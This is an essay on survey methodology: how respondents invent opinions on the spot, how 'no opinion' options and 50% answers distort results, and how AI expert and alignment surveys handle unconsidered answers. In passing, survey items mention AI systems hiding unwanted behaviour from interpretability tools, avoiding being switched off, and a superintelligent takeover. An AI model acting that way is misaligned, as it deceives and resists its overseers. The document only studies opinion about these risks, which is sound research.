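Every method of combining estimates assumes that respondents had a view to report. Political scientists began to doubt this in the 1960s, after people who were asked the same survey questions several times kept changing their answers for no clear reason. Many seemed to have made up an answer on the spot. Respondents to forecasting surveys may make up some of their probabilities in the same way.

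### Answers that change at random

Philip Converse raised these doubts after studying a panel of American voters interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, Smith (1981) reports that people's answers correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. The national totals hardly moved, so if people had really changed their minds, almost equal numbers would have had to switch in each direction. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although real changes of mind should have built up over the longer period.

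Converse proposed that some people had a firm view and gave the same answer every time, while everyone else answered at random. He called these random answers "non-attitudes". He tested the idea with interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. Those who gave the same answer both times should be a mixture of people with firm views and people who happened to guess the same way twice. On one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, these assumptions predicted the correlations almost perfectly. On others the fit was looser, and a few people had apparently changed their minds. In the most extreme case, the model implied that up to 80% of respondents had no real position.

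Critics blamed the questions instead, because someone with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently each time. Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same panel to reject the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. Smith thinks hidden non-attitudes are common, but he sees no sharp line between a firm view and a blind guess, because many people have weak or half-formed opinions, or sincerely form opinions when asked.

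### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The debate over the panel is hard to settle because nobody can observe whether a person has a view on housing policy. Researchers have therefore asked about things on which almost nobody could have a view. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two very obscure laws, the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act. According to Smith, between 26% and 31% of people gave an opinion. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing a "Public Affairs Act" that had never existed, and 33% took a side.

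Far fewer people give an opinion when the question includes a filter, which lets them say they have none. Smith's example in *Educated Don't Knows* asks whether people favour or oppose an act "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?" *Other problems with polls*, a page from an online psychology textbook, reports that at most 10% still gave a view on the invented law when "no opinion" was offered.

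Many of the people who answered used the name of the law as a clue rather than choosing at random. The Monetary Control Act was about bank regulation, but some respondents assumed that it would curb inflation and supported it for that reason. They might well give the same answer a year later, since neither the name nor their dislike of inflation would have changed. A person who has never considered the chance of some catastrophe may likewise say 1% because the event sounds far-fetched, and give the same answer next year. Her answer would be stable, but the organisers would learn from it only how the question sounded to her.

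In the American experiments, less educated people were more likely to give an opinion on the obscure or invented laws, but this difference disappeared when the question had a filter. In Britain, *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the public also evaluated policies that did not exist. *Fictitious Knowledge* (2009), a blog post about that study, reports that people with more interest in politics did so more often. They may feel that they ought to have an opinion. Experts could feel this even more strongly about their own field, although these studies did not test experts.

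The survey setting also puts pressure on people to answer. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) reports further experiments with three invented issues and concludes that people answer largely because of how interviewers ask the question and handle a "don't know". An online survey has no interviewer, but a form that requires a number in every box probably has much the same effect.

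### Do filters remove the wrong people?

A "no opinion" option filters out invented opinions, but Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that it also filters out people who have real views. Answering a question properly means recalling what you know and weighing it up, and the option lets people skip that work, a kind of shortcut Krosnick calls "satisficing". In nine experiments within three household surveys, the option most attracted people with less education and those who put little effort into the interview. People also chose it more often for questions asked later in a survey. That suggests fatigue, since whether someone has a view on an issue should not depend on when the question comes up.

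The researchers then tested whether offering a "no opinion" option made the remaining answers more reliable, as it should if it removes mostly random ones. They checked whether people gave the same answer when asked again later, and whether answers responded to a deliberate change in the question, such as support falling when a programme costs more. Answers collected without the option did no worse on either test. Many survey organisations now leave it out. Adam Berinsky gave another reason to do so in 2004, when he found that "don't know" lets people avoid stating unpopular views on subjects such as racial integration.

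Defenders of filters can reply that consistency is a poor test. A person who judges a law by its name may give the same answer every time, so removing her would not make the remaining answers more consistent. Even random answers are hard to detect this way. Suppose people with a view repeat their answer 90% of the time and people without one do so 50% of the time. If 15% of a sample has no view, the overall rate is 84%, compared with 90% if a filter removes all of them. A study would need nearly 500 people in each version of the survey, all interviewed twice, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

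The main recent reply is an experiment by Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans online about eight political issues and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option, though everyone could skip any question. People without the option skipped 10 times out of 19,240, while those with it skipped or chose "don't know" 2,868 times, or 15% of the time. The share saying "don't know" was about 6% to 13% on six of the issues, but 20% on capital gains tax and 38.5% on the estate tax.

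Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how these people would have answered if they had had to choose. The option lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of all respondents, and average opposition from about 32.7% to 26.3%. If the option did not change anyone else's answer, the missing answers were about 57% in favour and 43% against. That is fairly close to the even split that guessing would produce, though real disagreement over the harder questions could also explain it.

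Offering a "don't know" option changed average support among people who gave an opinion by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The effect was much larger for people who knew little about politics. Those who could answer at most one of five factual questions split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, but only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it when they had one. Opinions on capital gains tax and vaccine mandates did not follow this pattern, so random guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

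Respondents who were offered the option but did not use it were also more confident in their answers, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and by 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as evidence that the option removes people without real views. It could equally be removing people with real but weak views, as Krosnick would expect, because they would also be less confident.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A filter makes little difference to the overall balance of opinion on a familiar issue, such as abortion, but can make a large difference among people who know little about an obscure one, such as the estate tax. A specialist who answers 30 questions across a broad field probably knows little about several of them. Random answers also distort a forecasting survey more than a yes-or-no poll. In a poll they pull the result towards an even split, which is often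 not far from the truth, but a random forecast of 50% is far from a considered estimate of 2%.

### When 50% means "I don't know"

People without a view often choose the middle of a scale. When Pew Research Center let people in the United States and Australia say that they had never heard of a world leader or were not sure, the share choosing the more moderate categories tended to fall. On a probability scale, the middle is 50%.

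In everyday speech, "fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. In a 1999 paper, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people carry the second meaning into surveys and write "50" without intending a probability of one half. The excess of 50s was larger when people had to supply their own number than when they marked a position on a printed scale.

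A follow-up question can distinguish people who say 50% because they think the outcomes are equally likely from those who are just unsure. The US Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans about their chance of living to a certain age, among other things, has asked this of some respondents who said 50%. Many said they were just unsure.

Other answers are vague too, because people round. In 2010, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used the same study to estimate how much each person rounds from their answers to many questions. They read 50% as anything from 25% to 75% if the person used only 0%, 50% and 100%, and as 45% to 55% if all the person's answers were multiples of 10. They allowed the whole range from 0% to 100% for a person who answered 50% to everything, because those answers give no usable information.

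Rounding matters most for unlikely events. Someone who rounds to the nearest 5% will answer 5% for anything between 2.5% and 7.5%, a threefold range. She will answer 0% for both a one-in-50 chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

Answers of 50% from people who have no view hardly affect the average forecast for a close election, but they can dominate the average for an unlikely event. Suppose 40% of a sample has no view and answers 50%, while everybody else has a view and averages 5%. The mean of the whole sample is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%, and 20 of those 23 percentage points come from people who meant "I don't know".

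The median is less sensitive, but it also moves. In a sample of 100, the 60 people with views give the 60 lowest answers. The middle of the whole sample falls at about the 50th lowest answer, which is 50/60 of the way up the answers from people with views, or their 83rd percentile. These invented figures show the size of the shift:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 12% | 15 |
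| 50%, meaning "I don't know" | 40 |

The answers from the 60 people with views have a mean of 5% and a median of 2%. For the whole sample, the mean is 23% and the median is 12%. If the people without a view had outnumbered the others, the median would have been 50%.

Deleting every 50% answer would fix this survey only because nobody with a view happened to think the chances were even. In most surveys some people do think so, and deleting their answers biases the result away from the middle. Deleting the 50% answers also misses people who had no view but gave a different number. For example, a respondent might say 1% because a catastrophe sounds far-fetched, and nothing about that answer would look unusual.

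### Does more thought improve an estimate?

If unconsidered answers are the problem, organisers could ask people to think for longer. Psychologists have tested this by asking people the same question twice.

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, either immediately or three weeks later. Second guesses were on average worse than first ones, but the average of a person's two guesses was better than either. Its mean squared error was about 6% lower than the first guess's when the second guess was immediate, and about 16% lower when it came three weeks later. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess, and a delayed one helped about a third as much.

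Two guesses help when their errors differ. If each has a typical error e, and r is the correlation between the errors, then:

typical error of the average = e × √((1 + r)/2)

Averaging a person's two guesses reduces the root-mean-square error by only 2.5% if the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.9, and by 13% if it is 0.5. Waiting three weeks between guesses presumably helps because people forget their first answer and think of other things. Averaging does not help someone with no view who answers 50% both times.

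In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to lower the correlation. They asked students for the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate based on those reasons. Averaging the two answers reduced these students' errors by about 4%, but it barely helped students who had simply guessed again. Here too, averaging a student's first answer with another person's reduced errors more than averaging it with the student's own second answer.

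These gains are small, and they come from quizzes on which people's errors partly cancel out. More thought can make an answer worse when most of what comes to mind is misleading. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the share of people who wrongly choose Sydney rises from 78% to 90% if each person thinks of nine considerations instead of three.

Hearing other people's views also has mixed effects. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues let students in Zurich revise their estimates of facts about Switzerland after seeing what others had said. The students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole became hardly any more accurate. Discussion helped more in a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires. Groups of five discussed general-knowledge questions and agreed on answers, and the average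 of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's original guesses.

Discussion lets people exchange reasons, while a list of other people's numbers mostly shows them what the group thinks. This may explain why the two experiments had different results, and it fits the IDEA forecasters' improvement after discussion. But the organisers could check the answers to all these questions. The results show that thought and discussion can help when people already know something relevant, and provide little evidence about questions where nobody knows anything relevant.

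### Four ways to find unconsidered answers

If organisers can't get every respondent to think for longer, they can at least try to find out which respondents have already thought about the question. Surveys on AI have used several of the tools below.

| Tool | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Skip instruction | People who know they have no view and are willing to leave a blank | People who answer anyway; the reason for each blank |
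| "No opinion" option | People who will admit to having no view | Whether they are ignorant, torn or tired; what they would have answered |
| Confidence rating | How sure people feel about the answer they gave | Whether they had thought about it before; sure answers made up on the spot |
| Question on prior thought | Whether the subject is new to the respondent, by her own account | How good her thinking was; careful thinking done during the survey |

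Telling people they may skip questions is the easiest option to add and seems to be the weakest. Elkjær and Wlezien told people this only once, before the survey began, and their experiment recorded only ten skips. This shows that permission alone achieves almost nothing, at least with a paid online panel. An instruction beside each question, such as "leave this blank if you have not considered it", might work better.

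Many more people choose "no opinion" when a survey offers it, but not all for the same reason. In the 1956 election survey, interviewers recorded different kinds of non-answer separately. Smith calculates that about 61% of these non-answers came from people with no opinion and 34% from people who were unsure or thought that it depended. The rest were unclear. An expert who has studied a question for years and finds the evidence evenly balanced might tick the same box as someone who has never considered it. Separate boxes for "I have not thought about this" and "I have thought about it but can't give a number" would distinguish them.

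When a survey asks people to rate their confidence, organisers can keep everybody's answer and report results with and without the unsure people. Questions that get more "don't know" answers also tend to get lower average confidence ratings from the people who do answer. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half the variation in average confidence among those who answered.

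Confidence ratings are less good at identifying individuals who have no view. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, 79% of the people who answered a question on the estate tax said they were fairly or extremely sure, yet 38.5% of those offered "don't know" chose it. The unsure respondents are too few to account for everyone who would have said "don't know" if they could, so some of those people must have given an opinion and then called themselves fairly sure of it.

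Of the four tools, only a question about prior thought directly tests whether an answer is new. Unlike a confidence rating, it can distinguish an expert who is unsure after years of study from one who is unsure because she has just met the question. But it depends on people's memory and honesty, and someone who feels she ought to have considered the subject may say she has. People who often think about an issue also don't necessarily have more settled views. In an experiment within the 1978 General Social Survey, a national American survey, attitudes to feminism and to abortion were no more closely related among people who said they often thought about the issue than among other people.

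The wording matters because people can think a question through during the survey itself. A respondent who has never seen a question before but spends 20 minutes on it must answer "no" to "Had you thought about this before today?" Organisers who want to keep such answers should also ask respondents how long they spent on the question, or record the time.

With a large enough sample, organisers can learn more by offering a "no opinion" option to a random half of the respondents. In the example with the unconsidered 50s, the half without the option would average 23%. In the other half, 40% would choose "no opinion" and the rest would average 5%. The organisers could then calculate that those who chose "no opinion" would otherwise have averaged (23% − 0.6 × 5%)/0.4, or 50%, without guessing which of the 50s were real estimates. The method also works for people who make up low numbers, provided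 that they choose "no opinion" when it is offered. If those who chose it would have averaged about the same as everyone else, the option reduced the number of answers without much changing the average.

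## How do AI and alignment surveys separate considered from unconsidered answers?

The 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, whose milestone forecasts turned out so differently, belong to a series called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The series is also the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see about a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Its organisers ask respondents how much they had previously thought about the subject, which gives us a rare chance to compare people who had thought about it with people who hadn't.

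### How the Expert Survey works

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, the organisers of the 2023 round wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues. They offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about catastrophe would have no special reason to join. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 people (15%) who took part.

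Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Everyone got one of three versions of the main question on catastrophe, all of which asked for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. One version asked about AI advances in general, one set a limit of 100 years, and one asked about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI. Respondents also got a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as an example.

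Respondents skipped few of the questions they saw, although this design led some readers to think that most had skipped the ones on extinction. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question had all been the least worried.

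That calculation covers only people who started the survey. It leaves out the 85% who never took part, some of whom had thought about the subject a great deal. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. In 2024 the organisers asked people who didn't want to take part why. Only 12 replied, and two of them gave as one reason that they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have.

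Few respondents skipped each question, which reduces the risk of bias from skipping. But it also means that the option to skip can't have removed many of the respondents without a considered view, unless there were few of them to begin with.

### The question on prior thought

To find out how familiar respondents were with the subject, the organisers asked them how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Each of the five possible answers came with an example.

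| Answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Very little | "I can't remember thinking about this." |
| A little | "It has come up in conversation a few times" |
| A moderate amount | "I read something about it now and again" |
| A lot | "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic" |
| A great deal | "This has been a particular interest of mine" |

Only the top two answers describe someone who had a view before the survey. A researcher who ticks "a moderate amount" has read about the subject but, going by the examples, has not thought about it enough to have her own views. She still gives a probability of extinction in the same survey.

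The question is also broader than the estimates readers most want to check. Social impacts include unemployment, inequality and propaganda, so an economist who studies automation could truthfully answer "a great deal" without having spent an hour thinking about extinction. The question also doesn't measure thinking done during the survey, although respondents have little time for that when the whole form takes 15 minutes.

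In 2023, respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this result to answer the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, since people who had barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have joined because of it. Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", which puts a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety, so campaigners can't account for the 5% median.

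The result says much less about the quality of the answers. Because most people give round numbers, two quite different groups can easily have the same median. Here are two invented groups of 100 people:

| Answer | Little prior thought | Much prior thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 30 |
| 5% | 20 | 25 |
| 10% | 25 | 20 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 |
| **Median** | 5% | 5% |
| **Mean** | 9% | 16% |

The people who had thought more are two and a half times as likely to say 50%, but the median doesn't show this difference. So the medians in the real survey could match because people give the same answers after careful thought as they would in a snap judgement, but they could also match if careful thought changes some people's answers a lot.

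AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar, though somewhat higher, estimates of the risk than those who had thought less. It uses this to argue against the suspicion that people who write 5% really mean a tiny chance and don't know how to express it. If that were so, those who had thought more should have noticed the mistake and given lower figures. The argument is reasonable, and it suggests that the 5% isn't merely a mistake that a little reflection would correct.

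### Why higher numbers from people who had thought more don't show better judgement

The survey doesn't show that the higher numbers are better. It compared different people, who had decided for themselves how much to think about the subject, and people who worry about something have a reason to think about it more.

Suppose 1,000 researchers make a snap estimate of the risk when they first hear of the problem, with 600 saying 2% and 400 saying 20%. A quarter of those who said 2% and half of those who said 20% then read widely about it, and nobody changes their estimate. The 350 people who have read widely now average 12%, and the 650 who have not average 8%. The gap looks like an effect of reading, but it exists only because people with higher estimates were more likely to read.

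People who are especially interested in a topic can give very different answers from the wider field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the Expert Survey's question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend. It also lists a small change in the wording, the use of bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

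Even if thinking did cause the higher estimates, they could still be wrong. People who read about AI risk mostly see the same few arguments, and if those arguments are misleading, more reading will make the error worse, as more reflection did in the Sydney and Canberra example. Only outcomes could show which group judges better, and nobody will learn the outcome in time to score the answers.

The match between the medians may also be out of date. AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers analysed answers from 1,580 respondents, and the median for the general version of the question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

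The median may have doubled because of only a small change in opinion. When the organisers combined the three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who had answered gave at least 10%. If perhaps 10 or 20 people in that 51% had said 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. The mix of respondents may also have changed, since the response rate dropped from 15% to 10%, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

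### Specialists who distrust their own numbers

Another way to get considered answers is to survey only people who work on the subject. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people working on long-term risks from AI how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been. He asked separately about two causes: humanity doing too little technical safety research, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, but many called their numbers unstable or off the cuff.

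These people thought about AI risk for a living, but many had apparently not considered how probable a disaster was. A researcher can spend years on how an AI system might come to deceive its developers without needing to decide whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 30%. A question about how much she has thought about the subject will put her in the top category, even though she may have come up with her probability on the spot.

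Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett measured this kind of doubt directly. In a survey from the same year, they asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several scenarios, such as a single superintelligent system taking over or a war made worse by AI. They received 75 responses. Respondents also rated how certain they were of their answers, from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain), and the median rating was 2.

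These specialists had presumably thought about the question and found the evidence thin. Using the ratings to exclude everyone who felt unsure would have removed most of the specialists and kept only the few who felt sure.

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts measured exposure more concretely, by asking whether they knew particular ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such concepts.

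Asking about specific ideas avoids a problem with asking how much someone has thought, which is that "a lot" means different things to different people. But it measures familiarity with one group's vocabulary. An engineer may have worked out that a robot can't fetch coffee if somebody switches it off, and still not know the term for this idea. Field's result also has the same weakness as the Expert Survey's, because concern may lead people to learn the concepts, or learning the concepts may lead to concern. Respondents may also claim to know terms they don't, just as people have given opinions on laws that did not exist. An organiser could check for this by adding an invented concept to the list.

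On some subjects, hardly anyone in a general sample would have a considered view. Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad's 2025 survey on digital minds (computer systems that have experiences of their own) therefore drew its 67 respondents from digital minds research, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. These respondents were more likely to have thought about the questions, but selecting them this way also introduces a bias that more careful questions can't remove, because people who think digital minds are impossible seldom choose to study them.

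### The 2026 alignment polls

The difficulties are clearest in a series of quick polls on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), an organisation that wants AI systems to show compassion towards all sentient beings, ran the polls in 2026 to see where people in the field disagreed. Respondents marked on a scale how much they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "Current AIs are capable of suffering".

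CaML held the first round of its poll in June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, asked people to spend two minutes on it and later added that they should give their own best guess. For the next round, which had 15 statements, CaML asked for less than five minutes, or under 20 seconds a statement, which is enough time to report an existing view but not to form a new one.

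In that round CaML also told respondents that "% agree is your % credence in a given position", credence being another word for a degree of belief. This turns an opinion poll into a probability survey, but the scale doesn't suit the purpose well. It has "neutral" in the middle, with percentages of agreement on one side and of disagreement on the other. The natural conversion is:

credence = 50% + ½ × percentage agreement (counting disagreement as negative)

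On this reading, full agreement means certainty that the statement is true, and "30% disagree" means a credence of 35%. That fits how Tidmarsh had explained "30% disagree" in a first-round reply, as "probably not". But a person with a credence of 30% who follows the later instruction literally will choose "30% agree". The conversion turns that into 65%, so somebody who thinks the statement is probably false counts as a supporter.

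Some of the statements have no obvious probability. CaML asked whether compassion should be one of the characteristics that alignment promotes, and 89% of respondents agreed. Someone who slightly agreed might have thought the claim was only fairly likely to be right, or been certain that compassion deserved a small place. In the first round, one respondent considered the statement that competition between several powers will destroy over 90% of the future's value. She found that a single vote had to express both how bad the outcome was and how likely. She thought risks of extreme suffering were far worse than the statement described, so even full agreement felt like an understatement, but she also thought the word "will" was too strong.

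### What a vote in the middle means

The main problem, which CaML lists among its caveats, is that the polls did not distinguish between neutrality and uncertainty. Some people who were unsure about a statement may have skipped it, and others may have chosen the middle. Apart from the comments, CaML had no way to tell someone who chose the middle because they were unsure from a well-informed person whose credence was close to 50%.

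Comments on the June polls show that answers could fall in or near the middle for different reasons. When Brazilek and colleagues asked whether research into the suffering of digital minds was tractable enough to work on, one person wrote only "I don't know." Another said she didn't know enough to agree or disagree with the statement on competing powers. A third neither agreed nor disagreed that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, because he thought robust alignment had nothing to do with current training methods. Tidmarsh replied that this sounded like strong disagreement. A fourth expected fierce competition in the short term but a single winner or more cooperation later, so she averaged the two and disagreed slightly.

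Only the last of the four says where she voted. But if all four had chosen the middle, the organisers would have recorded four credences of 50%, and perhaps none of them would have agreed that this described their belief.

CaML reports the average vote on each statement as its "lean", from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement. If 40 people vote +3 on a statement and 20 vote 0, the lean is +2. If the 20 who voted 0 have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, a third of the informed respondents are undecided. If they have never considered the statement, everyone with a view agrees with it and the true lean is +3. The votes are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which is correct.

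Skipped statements pose a different problem, because nobody knows how many people skipped them or why. The second round drew 1,444 votes, an average of 96 per statement, but the statement that research on risks of extreme suffering was on track drew only 73. Some people may have skipped it because they had no view, and others because they were tired, since it came eighth on the list.

The spread of the votes helps a little, because it can show whether respondents disagree with one another or are each uncertain. CaML also put 14 of the statements to a panel of 14 researchers. Among the wider community, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's inner workings. The panel's lean was only +0.4, and CaML describes the panel as more uncertain. But the standard deviation of its votes was 2.6,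 so many panellists must have leaned clearly one way or the other and cancelled each other out.

The panellists had probably thought about these subjects more than most forum readers, but they were far from representative of the field. CaML says most of them focus on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). One reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more with a strong interest in suffering. Together they made up half the panel, and CaML accepted the criticism as fair.

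This make-up affected at least one result. The panel leaned towards agreeing that, at the margin, work on s-risks is more important than work on existential risks (+1.2), while the community leaned equally far towards disagreeing (−1.2). The panellists may have thought hard about s-risks because they already considered them important, so their agreement is weak evidence of what other alignment researchers would conclude after the same amount of thought. CaML calls for a more rigorous study of opinion in the field, modelled on Caviola's work on digital minds.

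### Informed opinion, or too thin to count as belief?

AI Impacts defends asking for such numbers even though it doesn't consider them reliable forecasts. The survey showed that some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, which had often been denied. Governments also have to rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it. AI Impacts argues that rough guesses from many well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge, and that these rough guesses are a reason to start a proper investigation.

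The opposite view is that respondents made up many of these numbers on the spot, so the numbers don't describe beliefs and may not affect what respondents work on or worry about. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. As the article points out, this does not contradict the Expert Survey, because a person can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something else. But it does show that a probability given on request is poor evidence of what a researcher thinks about.

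Which view is right depends on what the numbers are for. The claim that nobody in AI is worried is false if many researchers with views of their own give the risk a substantial probability, as the respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" did. The thousands of other answers, some of which may have been made up on the spot, add little to that argument. Even the considered answers are weak evidence about whether the risk is closer to 1% or 10%, and the unconsidered ones mainly show which small number sounds reasonable to a person who works in AI.

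Organisers could test how much unconsidered answers affect the results by splitting the sample, as they can to test a "no opinion" option. CaML's instructions ask for a best guess and don't mention skipping, so a future survey could tell a random half of its respondents to leave blank, or mark, any statement they had never considered. This would be easy to add to the Expert Survey, which already assigns different questions at random. With 1,489 respondents, as in the combined 2024 results, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 or 8 points in the share of people who answer at least 10%. It would show whether the instruction changes the results, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

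### A specimen item

A better question would record separately what a middle vote combines. This example turns CaML's statement on interpretability tools into an event that either happens by a fixed date or doesn't.

*Statement: By the end of 2030, a company that develops AI will publicly report that one of its models hid unwanted behaviour from the company's interpretability tools.*

1. Before today, how much had you thought about this statement or one very like it? *(Not at all / It had come up / I had thought about it without reaching a view / I had reached a view / I had worked on it)*
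2. How likely is it that the statement will come true? *(____%, or tick one: I have no view / I have thought about it but can't give a number / I find the statement unclear)*
3. Suppose you spent a week studying the question and discussing it with well-informed people who disagree with you. What range are you 80% sure would contain your new probability? *(From ____% to ____%)*

The last question asks how far the estimate might move, not in which direction, because a consistent person expects upward and downward moves to cancel out on average. If she expects a week's study to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now. She can still expect a large change. Suppose she says 20%, and thinks further study has a one-in-four chance of raising that to 50% and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 10%. Her expected new probability is still 20% (¼ × 50% + ¾ × 10%), but the average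 size of the move is 15 points.

A range also works better than a number of percentage points when the probability is small, because a move from 1% to 3% is only 2 points but triples the estimate.

Four people who would all have voted in the middle of CaML's scale might answer like this:

| Prior thought | Probability | Range after a week | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked on it | 50% | 45–55% | Finds the evidence balanced and expects no surprises |
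| Had worked on it | 50% | 10–90% | Knows what evidence would settle the matter but hasn't seen it |
| Not at all | 50% | 15–85% | Has made a first guess and would happily revise it |
| Not at all | No view | – | Has no belief to report |

The questions take longer to answer than a single vote, so an organiser who wants to cover 15 statements might show each person a random five. The question on prior thought comes first here because someone who has just given a precise probability may exaggerate how much she had thought about it.

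Respondents may misjudge how much their views would change, but organisers can check this without waiting until 2030. They could pay a random sample to study for the week and then ask for their probabilities again. If people judge their uncertainty well, about 80% of the new answers will fall within the ranges they gave.

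## Do answers about AI change when the question is worded differently?

Organisers can also test how settled an answer is by asking the same question in different words. A woman who knows how far she lives from her office will give matching answers in miles and kilometres, but if she has never thought about it, she might say "about ten" to both. Similarly, a researcher with a settled view of when machines will outperform people should give nearly the same date however the question is worded. If a small change in wording moves the answers by decades, many respondents probably made them up on the spot.

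People can answer both questions consistently and still be wrong. If their answers are inconsistent, they may have understood the questions differently, so the inconsistency doesn't prove that they had no view.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has tested the effects of question wording since 2016. Its organisers give different versions of a question to random groups of respondents. The groups should hold much the same views on average, so any difference between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the questions. The results don't show any individual giving contradictory answers, because each version goes to a different group.

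### A year or a probability

The survey uses two formats to ask when AI will reach a milestone. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents say in how many years the milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers in the two formats should agree, since someone who answers "20 years" for a 50% chance should also answer "50%" for 20 years.

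People's answers imply later dates when they are asked how likely something is by a given year (the fixed-years format) than when they are asked for the year in which it reaches a given probability (the fixed-probabilities format). In the 2016 survey, the expected wait for machines that can do every task was about 29% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format, according to a regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. That estimate was only just statistically significant, but the format affected the answers to all the survey's forecasting questions. The 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction. In the 2023 survey, which had a much larger sample, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years in the fixed-years format.

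Alexander gives an example from 2016, in which researchers were asked about AI's ability to sort unfamiliar images into classes. They gave AI a 50% chance of managing this by 2020 when the question asked for a date, but also 50% by 2026 when it asked for the chance of success by that year. To be consistent, the 2026 figure should have been higher, because it allowed six more years of research.

Part of the difference may come from the analysis. The organisers fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then average the curves. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40. A curve through those points reaches 50% after about 65 years, whereas in the other format she would have named the 50% date herself. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both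 require judgement calls.

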